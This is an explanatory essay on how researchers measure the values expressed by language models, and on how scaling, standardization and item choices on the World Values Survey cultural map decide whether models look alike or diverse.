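# How the resolution of a measurement decides whether AI models look homogeneous or diverse

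## What does it mean to say that AI models share the same values?

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about religion, abortion, family and money. Researchers have begun to measure the values expressed in those answers, mostly with questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. In this literature, "values" means patterns in answers, such as which consideration takes priority when two conflict, or how acceptable a behaviour is rated on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers can measure these patterns without settling whether anything like conviction lies behind them.

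Many of these studies bear on the claim, usually called homogenization, that AI models hold or are converging on the same values. The evidence conflicts. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found near-perfect agreement among ten models on everyday dilemmas, whereas *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found models several units apart on a map of cultural values where two or three units can separate one country from another. Both results can be correct, because the studies used different questions and scored the answers differently. The claim itself is also ambiguous, since "the same values" can mean at least four things.

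### What happens when a model takes a survey

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. If a setting called temperature is zero, the model always picks the most likely option. At higher temperatures it picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

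Developers first train a model to predict a large collection of text written by people with widely differing views. Post-training, the training that comes afterwards, shapes how the model answers users. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage as learning to simulate many characters and the second as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. If so, the Assistant is the character who answers when researchers survey a model. Even Anthropic, which proposed this account, is not fully confident in it, and leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no character.

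In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply good answers for the model to imitate. Other methods work from rewards, or from comparisons in which one answer beats another, and there a slight preference can grow into a near certainty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out why. In the ideal case, training on rewards changes the probability of each answer according to the rule

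new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Take two answers that start out equally likely, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At β = 10 the better-rewarded answer ends up with a probability of 73%, and at β = 50 with more than 99%.

The same team then trained three models towards one end of a cultural contrast, such as individualism against collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. With further training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when told to. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, instead trained models on a mix of two groups' majority opinions (Democrats' and Republicans', for instance), in proportions from 0 to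 100%. On questions the training had covered, the models' answers tilted further than the data did, though much less so when the models reasoned before answering. Both experiments used data built for the purpose, so they show what post-training can do to a model's answers, but not how far any company's own post-training does it.

To survey a model, a researcher puts the question and its answer options into the prompt, tells the model to reply with a number, and repeats the process. Nguyen and Ahmad opened with "You are a human being" in thirty variants of wording and tone, and ran one of the variants ten times. Other researchers ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option, or read the probabilities that the model gives to the option labels. None of these methods has a close human counterpart. A model survey repeatedly questions what is, in effect, one respondent, instead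 of taking one answer from each of many people as a national survey does.

### Four claims under one word

Most readers will take the claim to mean that different models give similar answers to the same questions. Even this reading has weaker and stronger versions. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit and found that all three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. They warn of "value homogenization". But models can share a preference and still differ widely, since one might favour growth in 55% of such conflicts and another in 90%.

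A different claim is that models' answers resemble those of people from one culture, usually a Western one. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer as a typical human being, and its answers fell among those of Catholic Europe.

Homogenization can also mean that a single model gives nearly the same answer every time it faces the same question. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports a test in which twelve models made each of a set of clinical decisions ten times. It measured variation by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers to a case agree and 1 when they split evenly between two options. The median entropy was 0 for eleven of the models and 0.855 for a panel of physicians. The comparison is a little unfair, because the panel's figure measures disagreement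 among different physicians, while each model's figure measures variation in its own answers. A single doctor who faced the same case ten times might be just as consistent. Still, the result shows that repeated answers from one model can't stand in for the range of medical opinion.

The remaining claim is that a model may make societies look more alike than they are, for example when it estimates how Nigerians, Swedes and Japanese would each answer a question.

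Writers easily confuse these claims. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) defines homogenization as output becoming less diverse, which is a claim about variety, but its example, that fine-tuned models skew to the political left, is a claim about direction. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) is more careful and separates sameness within one model from sameness between models.

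### Do models make human societies look alike?

The largest test of this is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). It compares four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in ten different situations. Each model estimated the average rating in each society for each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. For each combination, the team divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimates vary as much between societies as the survey averages do. Each model's average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49. The team first found this reduced variation in GPT-5,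 then preregistered the prediction that the other three models would show it too, and all three did.

A tendency to avoid extreme ratings does not explain the shortfall, because within any one society the models spread their ratings across situations more widely than the respondents did. Sampling noise in the survey accounts for little of it. In a smaller test, prompts in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model. The survey's samples were not nationally representative and consisted largely of students, but GPT-5's estimates hardly improved when the team asked it about students in particular.

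Ignorance explains more of the narrow spread in the models' estimates, which correlated only weakly with the surveyed differences, at .23 to .33 on average. With correlations that low, the way to keep the squared error small is to guess close to the overall average, with a spread of roughly the correlation times the true spread, or a quarter to a third of it. By that standard, the models' estimates were, if anything, too spread out. So the ratio of less than half need not reflect any pull towards uniformity, and Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out.

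*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, points to the same conclusion using different data. It had four models, now well behind the frontier, predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries who had answered the World Values Survey (WVS). The WVS has asked about values and beliefs since 1981 in about 100 countries. After adjustment for income, health and similar factors, the actual differences between countries ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, while the differences the models predicted typically stayed between −0.5 and +0.5.

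On the WVS's own central questions, however, the flattening mostly disappears. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models how people in 40 countries would answer the ten questions behind the survey's cultural map, which places countries on two axes of values. Compression appeared in three of the eight combinations of model and axis, most strongly for Claude Opus 4.8 on the axis from traditional to secular values, with a ratio of 0.65. Abels and colleagues suggest, in discussing their own work on the map, that models may recover its patterns more easily because scholars have written so much about it. They still found that answers fell short of the target country's position, but they had picked mostly countries at the map's edges, where shrinking is easiest to see. Averaging may also help explain the difference. Each axis combines several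 questions, so if a model's picture of a country shifts all the answers in the same direction, the axis can keep its full width even when answers to the individual questions vary too little between countries.

Models can also make people within a country look too much alike. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of WVS respondents and had them predict each person's answers. The standard deviation of a Llama model's predictions was 1.22 times that of the human answers before post-training and 0.59 times after supervised fine-tuning. For the question of whether a man can justifiably beat his wife, a version trained further on survey data predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in eleven countries, although the Kenyan average was 3.44 on a ten-point scale. Few developers would want an assistant to give any answer other than "never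 justifiable" as its own view, but that answer is wrong as a description of Kenyan opinion.

### Why one claim can hold without the others

That example shows that two of the claims are distinct, since a model can have a single fixed answer of its own and still, in principle, accurately describe how people elsewhere differ. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested come close to this. They kept most of the distance between countries when the prompt named a country, and took a single default position when it did not.

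Models can all resemble one culture without resembling each other. All the models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the half of the map that stands for self-expression over survival, but they were far apart within it. Ten models could also agree perfectly on answers that no human population gives. In the everyday-norms study, when the prompt named no society, the models' ratings came very close to their own estimates for the United States. They were further from the ratings Americans actually gave, which were only the 4th to 24th closest among the 90 societies, depending on the model.

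How steady a model's answers are is also independent of whether they agree with another model's. One model might answer 3 every time while another answers 8 every time. Post-training might produce such pairs. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good replies. The tuning moved Llama towards letting personal preference override cultural norms, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norms.

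### Resolution and the yardstick

Even if the question is only how alike models are, the answer depends on the resolution of the measurement, meaning the smallest difference between two models that it can distinguish from noise. Suppose one model gives the first of two options in a dilemma a probability of 55% and another gives it 95%. At temperature zero, both choose it every time, so the measured difference is zero. A question about how strongly each option appeals might reveal the difference immediately.

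Once a measurement has registered a difference, somebody has to say whether it is large, and that takes a fraction:

difference between models ÷ yardstick

Suppose two models average 6 and 7 on a ten-point question. If individual people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the models are 0.4 standard deviations apart and look much alike. If country averages have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, the same gap is 1.25 standard deviations, and the models are further apart than typical countries are from the mean. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) also reports its result relative to human variation, but measures agreement instead of difference. When models and human readers picked sentences out of a document, two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4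 times as much.

The value of the fraction depends on five choices. The items, or questions asked, determine where models can differ. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models answer WVS questions on behalf of ten countries and found that the models agreed more closely than people did on religion but less closely on happiness. The scaling of the axes determines how many units a given change of answer is worth, because dividing by a small standard deviation stretches every gap. That standard deviation usually comes from the reference population, meaning the people, countries or models against which a researcher compares the answers. Noise, the variation in one model's answers across repeats and rewordings, determines how large a gap must be to mean anything. The similarity score determines which differences count. A correlation, for example, is a perfect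 1 for two models whose preferences run in the same order and proportion, even if one model's are twice as strong.

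## How is a language model placed on the World Values Survey's cultural map?

Converting survey answers into a point on a map takes several steps of arithmetic, and each step affects how far apart two models can appear. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this for language models in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*. They asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT the ten questions behind the World Values Survey's cultural map and plotted the answers among those of 107 countries. Other researchers have since reused the procedure, often with the same prompts and constants.

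### The two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised the map. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress well-being, tolerance and individual autonomy. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how important religion is in a society. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries have kept much the same positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, while populations that grow richer and better educated tend to move towards the upper right.

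Inglehart found the axes by analysing survey data. In 1997 he reported that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty variables, from politics to sexual behaviour. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that a repeat of the analysis on surveys from 1995 to 1998 produced the same two dimensions, even though the data included 23 new countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart as saying that the self-expression axis was so persistent that it was "difficult to avoid finding it" in a broad range of societies. All this evidence comes from human populations, so it doesn't establish that the same axes organise language models' answers.

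### The ten questions

Ten items now fix a country's position, five mainly for each axis.

| Item | Main axis | What the respondent does | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Self-expression | Rates own happiness, from "very" to "not at all" | 4 |
| Trust | Self-expression | Says that most people can be trusted, or that one must be very careful | 2 |
| Petition signing | Self-expression | Has signed one, might, or never would | 3 |
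| Homosexuality | Self-expression | Rates it from never to always justifiable | 10 |
| Post-materialism index | Self-expression | Picks two of four national goals | 3 |
| Importance of God | Secular-rational | Rates it from "not at all" to "very" | 10 |
| Abortion | Secular-rational | Rates it from never to always justifiable | 10 |
| National pride | Secular-rational | Rates own pride, from "very" to "not at all" | 4 |
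| Respect for authority | Secular-rational | Calls an increase good or bad, or doesn't mind | 3 |
| Autonomy index | Secular-rational | Picks up to five of eleven qualities to teach children | 5 |

The post-materialism index gives the lowest score to a respondent who picks order and stable prices as the country's main goals, the highest to one who picks free speech and more say in government, and a score in between to one who picks a mixture. The autonomy index uses only four of the eleven qualities. It weighs obedience and religious faith against independence and determination, on a scale from −2 to 2 (*Inglehart's values*).

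Only three of the ten items have ten-point scales, and the other seven allow between two and five scores. This hardly matters for a country, because an average over a thousand or more people can take almost any value. But a model that gives the same answer every time can only get one of those few scores on each of the seven items. Two of the ten items also concern a nationality and a history of signing petitions, which a model lacks.

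### From answers to countries

Tao and colleagues drew the map from the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. They used the three latest waves, from 2005 to 2022, with 393,536 respondents in 112 countries and territories. Five of these, including Egypt and Qatar, are missing from the map because their data lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions.

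A one-point difference is much larger on a two-option question than on a ten-point one, so the team standardized the answers. For each question, they subtracted the mean over all respondents and divided by the standard deviation. A standardized answer of +1 is one standard deviation above the mean on any question.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then condenses the ten standardized answers into two scores. It treats each respondent as a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension per question. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread. These directions tend to mix all the questions together, so the team applied varimax rotation, which turns the two axes within their plane until each question counts heavily towards one axis and little towards the other. The first rotated axis corresponds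 to survival versus self-expression values, and the second to traditional versus secular values.

Together the two axes keep 39% of the variation in the answers. With ten unrelated questions they would keep 20%, so the answers are correlated, but the map still leaves out most of what distinguishes one respondent from another. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that two models with identical coordinates may still differ substantially on individual questions. Inglehart's figure of over half was higher, probably largely because he was comparing countries, and national averages cancel out much of the variation between individuals. Descriptions of the map differ on whether scores are calculated for countries or individuals. *World Value Survey Data*, a University of Denver page, describes factor scores for each country, whereas Tao and colleagues calculated a score for each respondent.

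Two formulas then convert the scores to the scale of the published map:

PC1′ = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

PC2′ = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

PC1 and PC2 are a respondent's scores on the two axes, and PC1′ and PC2′ are the horizontal and vertical map coordinates. The added constants shift all points equally, which leaves the distances between them unchanged and places a respondent who is exactly average on every question at (0.38, −0.01). If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 across respondents, as they usually do after this kind of analysis, the multipliers make one standard deviation among individuals equal to 1.81 map units horizontally and 1.61 vertically.

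Finally, the team averaged the positions of each country's respondents within each survey year, and then averaged those yearly means.

### Adding a model

The basic prompt began, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The survey question followed, with an instruction to reply only with a score or an option and to give no reasons. The team adjusted these instructions until the models reliably complied. It also wrote ten versions of the opening, with substitutes such as "typical person" or "world citizen". It set the temperature to zero, so it saw no need to repeat a prompt.

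The team standardized the model's answers with the human means and standard deviations, and applied the weights from the human PCA. The horizontal coordinate is therefore

x = 1.81 × Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ + 0.38

where aᵢ is the model's answer to question i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the human answers, wᵢ is the question's weight on the horizontal axis, and Σ means adding up over all ten questions. The vertical coordinate has the same form, with its own weights and constants. A model's final position is the average over the ten wordings. Its answers have no influence on the axes, much as if one more respondent had turned up after the analysis was finished.

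That respondent is then compared with whole countries, whose points are averages over many respondents. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, show how much difference the averaging makes. They invented 93,312 people with different combinations of values, had a model answer as each of them, and found that the resulting points covered a much broader region than countries do. A model's point is more like one of those individuals than a national average, even though it is plotted as if it were another country.

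### What a single answer is worth

For example, suppose a quarter of all respondents to the trust question say that most people can be trusted. The standard deviation of a two-option question with that split is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. A model that switches from "be very careful" to "can be trusted" moves one point, which is 1 ÷ 0.43, or 2.3 standard deviations.

How far that carries the model on the map depends on the weight. The 39% gives a rough idea of its size. Ten standardized questions have a total variance of 10, of which the two axes keep 3.9, or about 1.95 each. If five questions contributed equally to an axis, each would have a correlation of √(1.95 ÷ 5) = 0.62 with it, and a weight of 0.62 ÷ 1.95 = 0.32. The real weights differ from question to question, but with this one the switch moves the model by

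1.81 × 0.32 × 2.3 ≈ 1.3 map units

towards self-expression. On the homosexuality question, with the same weight and a standard deviation of 3 points, a one-step change moves the model by only 0.2 units. It would take seven steps on that scale to match one on trust.

On the trust question, a model that always gives the same answer is treated like a country where either everybody or nobody trusts others, and no such country exists. If the model switches its answer from distrust to trust, it moves as far on the map as a country would if all its inhabitants made the same change. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of trusting people would move a country 0.13 units.

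Averaging over the ten wordings makes the jump smaller only if the model's answer varies among them. If it changes its answer on trust in one wording out of ten, its average position moves by 0.13 units. But five of the twelve models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested gave the same answer on trust in all thirty of their wordings, and the position of a model like that differs by the full 1.3 units depending on which answer it gives.

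A researcher can avoid the jump by measuring the probability of each answer. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) presents models with everyday scenarios and rescales the probability of an answer, between 0 and 1, to the range of the matching survey question. A model evenly split on trust then scores halfway between the two options.

### Where five versions of GPT landed

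The five versions that Tao and colleagues tested were released between May 2020 and May 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. All five were on the self-expression side of the map, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at 0.20 map units, followed by Andorra at 0.21 and the Netherlands at 0.45. GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands (0.21) and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24). GPT-4 was not close to any country, and the nearest, Australia, was 0.86 away. Jordan was the furthest country from each of these four models, between 4.10 and 5.14 away.

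The team found the lean towards self-expression "remarkably consistent" and saw more variation on the vertical axis, but no trend over time. They describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the global average. The models' distances to countries put bounds on these differences. GPT-4o is 0.45 units from the Netherlands and GPT-4-turbo is 0.21, so the two models are at most 0.66 units apart. GPT-3.5-turbo is 1.04 units further from Jordan than GPT-4o is, so they are at least 1.04 units apart, about a quarter of the distance between Finland and Jordan.

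This is limited evidence of homogenization, in the sense of different models giving similar answers. One company made all five versions, and the team tested GPT-3 with only one prompt wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the others. The evidence that models resemble one group of cultures is better. Tao and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the English prompts, the mix of training texts, or the values of a development team based in the United States, but their data can't separate these.

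They also tested whether prompting could change a model's position on the map. In a second round, they opened the prompt by describing an average person born and living in a particular country, then measured how far the model's answers fell from that country's position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
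| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country helped most where the default answers were furthest off. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distance also rose for Andorra, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Even with the country named, GPT-4o's average distance was about as large as the distance from its default position to Uruguay.

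### What later studies confirmed

Both main results have held up on other companies' models. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with five open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama family, one from Google and two from OpenAI. All five fell on the self-expression side. Naming the country reduced the average distance for every model, and for Llama 3.3 it fell from 2.22 to 0.97. When software searched for better instructions, the best set-up improved on the handwritten prompt for every model except Llama 3.3, on countries the search had not used. Greco and colleagues likewise found that one of those OpenAI models, with no persona assigned, landed in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map. Researchers have also begun to use the map for other purposes. *Occupational Prompting Reveals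 Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the ten questions and the PCA but gives the model an occupation.

The replications agree less on how close together the models are. Eren and colleagues describe their five models as being in "a relatively tight region", with separations that are small compared with the spread of countries. Yet the average distance to all countries was 2.22 for Llama 3.3 and 3.15 for the larger OpenAI model. Two points' average distances to the same set of countries can't differ by more than the distance between the points, so these two models must be more than 0.9 units apart. That is over four times the distance between GPT-4o and Finland in the original study.

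Nguyen and Ahmad's models were much more scattered. The average position of the ten models they could place, (2.97, 0.59), was only 0.39 units from the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues. But GPT-4o-mini, at (6.05, −1.72), was 7.1 units from Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model at (1.81, 3.96). The other two models in the study have no position because the formula needs an answer to every question. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride.

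Some of the scatter may come from the choice of models, since nine of the twelve were small. Some may come from the arithmetic, because Nguyen and Ahmad fitted the PCA to country averages instead of individual respondents but still multiplied the scores by 1.81 and 1.61. Daryani and colleagues weight the components of each axis equally instead of using PCA weights, so the units on their map are different too.

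## Can one set of map positions support both verdicts?

Nguyen and Ahmad published a position for each of the ten models they could place, averaged over ten neutral wordings of the prompt. Here they are, from the most self-expressive model to the least:

| Model | Horizontal (survival to self-expression) | Vertical (traditional to secular) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
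| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |

Anyone who wants to show that models are alike can point to the horizontal coordinates. The formula places the average country at 0.38, and all ten models are to the right of it, whether their makers are American, European or Chinese. Anyone who wants to show the opposite can pick two models and measure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same company and the same model family, yet the distance between them is

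√((6.05 − 3.66)² + (−1.72 − 0.18)²) = √(5.71 + 3.61) = 3.05 map units

GPT-4o's nearest neighbour is Yi-6B, a small Chinese model only 0.5 units away.

Both arguments are arithmetically sound, because the shared lean depends on the average of the ten points and the distances between them depend on their spread. Horizontally, the models' average is 2.97, which is 2.59 units to the right of the average country, and their standard deviation is 1.5. The shared lean is therefore 1.8 times as large as the spread. Vertically, the average is only 0.6 units above the average country and the standard deviation is 2.1, with six models on the secular side and four on the traditional side. So the models lean the same way on one axis and have no common lean on the other. Reporting only which half of the map a model is in also lowers the resolution to two classes, which puts GPT-4o-mini, at 6.05, in the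 same class as Gemma2-2B, at 0.88.

Models can lean further in the same direction while also spreading further apart. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* reports that three small models clustered in the upper right of the map when asked the survey questions directly. When they instead chose between actions in everyday scenarios, all three moved further towards secular and self-expression values and became easier to tell apart.

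Whether a spread of 1.5 or 2.1 units is large depends on how far apart countries are on the map, which depends on how the researchers standardized the answers.

### One answer, two standard deviations

A researcher can standardize answers by the standard deviation of individual respondents or of country averages. Country averages vary much less, so dividing by their standard deviation makes every gap larger.

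The trust question shows by how much. In the pooled survey answers that Daryani and colleagues used, 28% of respondents said that most people can be trusted, and the standard deviation was 0.447. For country averages, Rao, in *Believe A Dane, Not An Albanian*, lists the trusting share in 90 countries and territories, using figures from the Integrated Values Surveys. The mean of those 90 shares is 25.1% and their standard deviation is 17.2 percentage points, or 0.172. A model that switches from "be very careful" to "can be trusted" therefore moves

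1 ÷ 0.447 = 2.2 standard deviations among respondents, or

1 ÷ 0.172 = 5.8 standard deviations among countries.

The table shows where each answer falls, measured from the corresponding mean.

| Who answers | Share answering "can be trusted" | In respondent standard deviations | In country standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always trusts | 100% | +1.6 | +4.4 |
| Denmark | 74% | +1.0 | +2.8 |
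| United States | 37% | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Albania | 3% | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| A model that never trusts | 0% | −0.6 | −1.5 |

The trusting model is unremarkable among respondents, since more than a quarter of them give the same answer. But that same answer makes it an outlier when it is compared with countries, 1.5 standard deviations beyond Denmark, the most trusting country on the list.

Little of the variation among countries is sampling error. With 1,000 interviews, chance moves a country's share by about one and a half percentage points, while the standard deviation among countries is 17 points. Our World in Data's *Trust* also finds that separate surveys broadly agree on which countries are trusting. Country averages are therefore a legitimate scale, but dividing by their standard deviation shows how unusual a model would be as a nation, rather than as a person, which requires dividing by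 the standard deviation among respondents.

The choice also changes the shape of the map, because it stretches some questions more than others. Moving from respondents to countries multiplies the gaps on a question by

respondents' standard deviation ÷ countries' standard deviation

which for trust is 0.447 ÷ 0.172 = 2.6. The factor is large because only about 15% of the variation in trust, (0.172 ÷ 0.447)², lies between countries, and the rest is disagreement among people in the same country. If half of the variation on some other question lay between countries, its factor would be only 1.4. Standardizing by countries therefore gives extra influence to exactly those questions on which countries differ least compared with their citizens.

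### Which rule did each study use?

Tao and colleagues standardized by respondents and applied the map's constants, taken from the World Values Survey Association's instructions, to each person's scores. Eren and colleagues did the same, as did *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, so distances in these three studies are in roughly comparable units.

Nguyen and Ahmad standardized the averages of 88 countries but kept the same constants to match the published map. Working with country averages is defensible. *Measuring the Machine* describes the map as a factor analysis of national-level indicators, and the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* calls the information in country maps and respondent maps "unique and complementary". Keeping the constants is the problem, because the size of a map unit depends on both the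 multiplier of 1.81 and the scores it multiplies. On Tao and colleagues' map, 1.81 units are one standard deviation among individuals. If the scores are standardized across countries instead, 1.81 units are one standard deviation among countries, which is a much smaller difference in answers.

By a rough estimate, the same disagreement would look almost twice as large on Nguyen and Ahmad's map as on Tao and colleagues'. Daryani and colleagues calculate a country's position on the self-expression axis as the plain average of five standardized answers, and across their 40 countries that average has a standard deviation of 0.338. For individuals, the standard deviation would be about √(1.95 ÷ 5) = 0.62, given that Tao and colleagues' two axes keep 39% of the variation and assuming the five questions count equally. Countries are then a little over half as spread out as people (0.338 ÷ 0.62 =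 0.54). The standard deviation of countries would therefore be about 0.54 × 1.81, or 1 map unit, on Tao and colleagues' map and 1.81 on Nguyen and Ahmad's.

The trust question gives a similar figure. Dividing by the respondents' standard deviation, a switch from distrust to trust is worth about 1.3 map units. Two axes account for more than 70% of the variation among countries on the ten questions, or about 3.5 of the 10 units of variance each, which gives each of five equal questions a weight of √(3.5 ÷ 5) ÷ 3.5 = 0.24. The switch is then worth

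1.81 × 0.24 × 5.8 ≈ 2.5 map units

which is most of the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini's position suggests that the units differ. Suppose a person gave the most self-expressive answer possible to all five of that axis's main questions. With the respondents' means and standard deviations from Daryani and colleagues, those answers add up to 8.3 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the person at 1.81 × 0.32 × 8.3 + 0.38 = 5.2. GPT-4o-mini is at 6.05. The true weights are unequal, and the other five questions also contribute a little, so 5.2 is not a hard limit. Still, when a model scores as more self-expressive than the questionnaire allows a person to be, the score is more likely to come from the scaling than from the model.

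The mismatch also weakens one of Nguyen and Ahmad's own comparisons. Their models' average position is close to the reference position from Tao and colleagues, and they treat this as a replication, but the two positions are probably in different units. Even if the units matched, the agreement would reveal little about any one model, because the models are typically 2.4 units from their own average.

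Daryani and colleagues avoided the problem by standardizing on respondents and using no constants. Their countries mostly fall within 0.70 of zero on each axis, so their distances can mislead anyone comparing studies. With no country named, GPT-5.5 was on average 0.55 units from the surveyed countries, whereas Tao and colleagues' GPT-4o was 2.42 units away. Much of this apparent fourfold improvement comes from the difference in scale. On the horizontal axis, one of Daryani and colleagues' units is worth about 1.81 ÷ 0.62 = 2.9 of Tao and colleagues', so 0.55 becomes roughly 1.6. Some of the remaining gap may come from the question, because GPT-5.5 estimated how a whole population of adults would answer, and such estimates can take moderate values that a single answer can't. Daryani and colleagues also report that the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of their map. Distances expressed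 as a ratio to that figure are far easier to compare across maps than distances in units.

### Are the models more spread out than countries?

Assume first that Nguyen and Ahmad's software scaled the countries' scores to a standard deviation of 1. Then the 88 countries have standard deviations of 1.81 map units horizontally and 1.61 vertically, simply because of the multipliers. The models' spread relative to the countries' is

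horizontal: 1.47 ÷ 1.81 = 0.8

vertical: 2.06 ÷ 1.61 = 1.3

By this measure, the ten models are somewhat more alike than countries in self-expression and somewhat less alike in how traditional they are.

However, some programs don't scale the scores, and the paper doesn't specify whether its program did. Unscaled scores keep the variance of their axis. If each axis holds 3.5 of the 10 units of variance, the countries' standard deviations rise to about 3.4 and 3.0 map units, and the ratios fall to 0.4 and 0.7. The models would then be more alike than the countries in both respects. But the published figure makes unscaled scores less likely. Its vertical axis stops at 2.6, and its caption lists only two models above that. With a standard deviation of 3.0, about seventeen of the 88 countries should also be above 2.6.

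A reader might also copy the ten points onto Tao and colleagues' map, since the shared constants make this seem valid. The countries' horizontal standard deviation there is only about 1 unit, so the models appear one and a half times as spread out as the countries. The same model coordinates can therefore give a horizontal ratio of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.5.

The direction of the axes is uncertain too. Tao and colleagues applied varimax rotation, but Nguyen and Ahmad's description mentions no rotation. If they did not rotate the axes, their horizontal axis may mix secular values with self-expression, and "the self-expressive half" would be broader than its name suggests. The distances between models would hardly change.

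### Cropped axes

The two models above the top of Nguyen and Ahmad's figure are Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, at 3.77 and 3.96. The figure marks them with triangles at its upper edge and gives their true coordinates beside them. But to a reader judging by eye, the triangles seem to be just above the other eight models, which lie between −1.72 and 2.11. Those eight models span 3.8 units, while all ten span 5.7.

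The verdict depends heavily on these two models. Without them, the models' vertical standard deviation falls from 2.1 to 1.3, or from 1.3 times the countries' to 0.8 times. The remaining eight models are then less spread out than countries on both axes. The choice of models therefore deserves attention as well as the map, since the two are among the smallest in the study and come from the same family. It would be reasonable to leave them out when studying the assistants that most people use, but not when asking whether language models in general can differ.

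On an uncropped axis, though, a few extreme points can squeeze all the countries into a small patch and make their differences look trivial. Greco and colleagues dealt with this by drawing a rectangle around the area that real countries cover and plotting their invented people both inside and outside it. *Occupational Prompting* draws each cultural region as a soft ellipse fitted to the positions of its countries. This makes it easier to see how much neighbouring regions overlap and whether a model is far from a whole region or only from the nearest country in it.

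### Ten answers, two coordinates

Even a perfectly scaled map can't show that two models are alike, because many combinations of ten answers produce the same two coordinates. If the models' positions differ, though, they must have answered at least one question differently.

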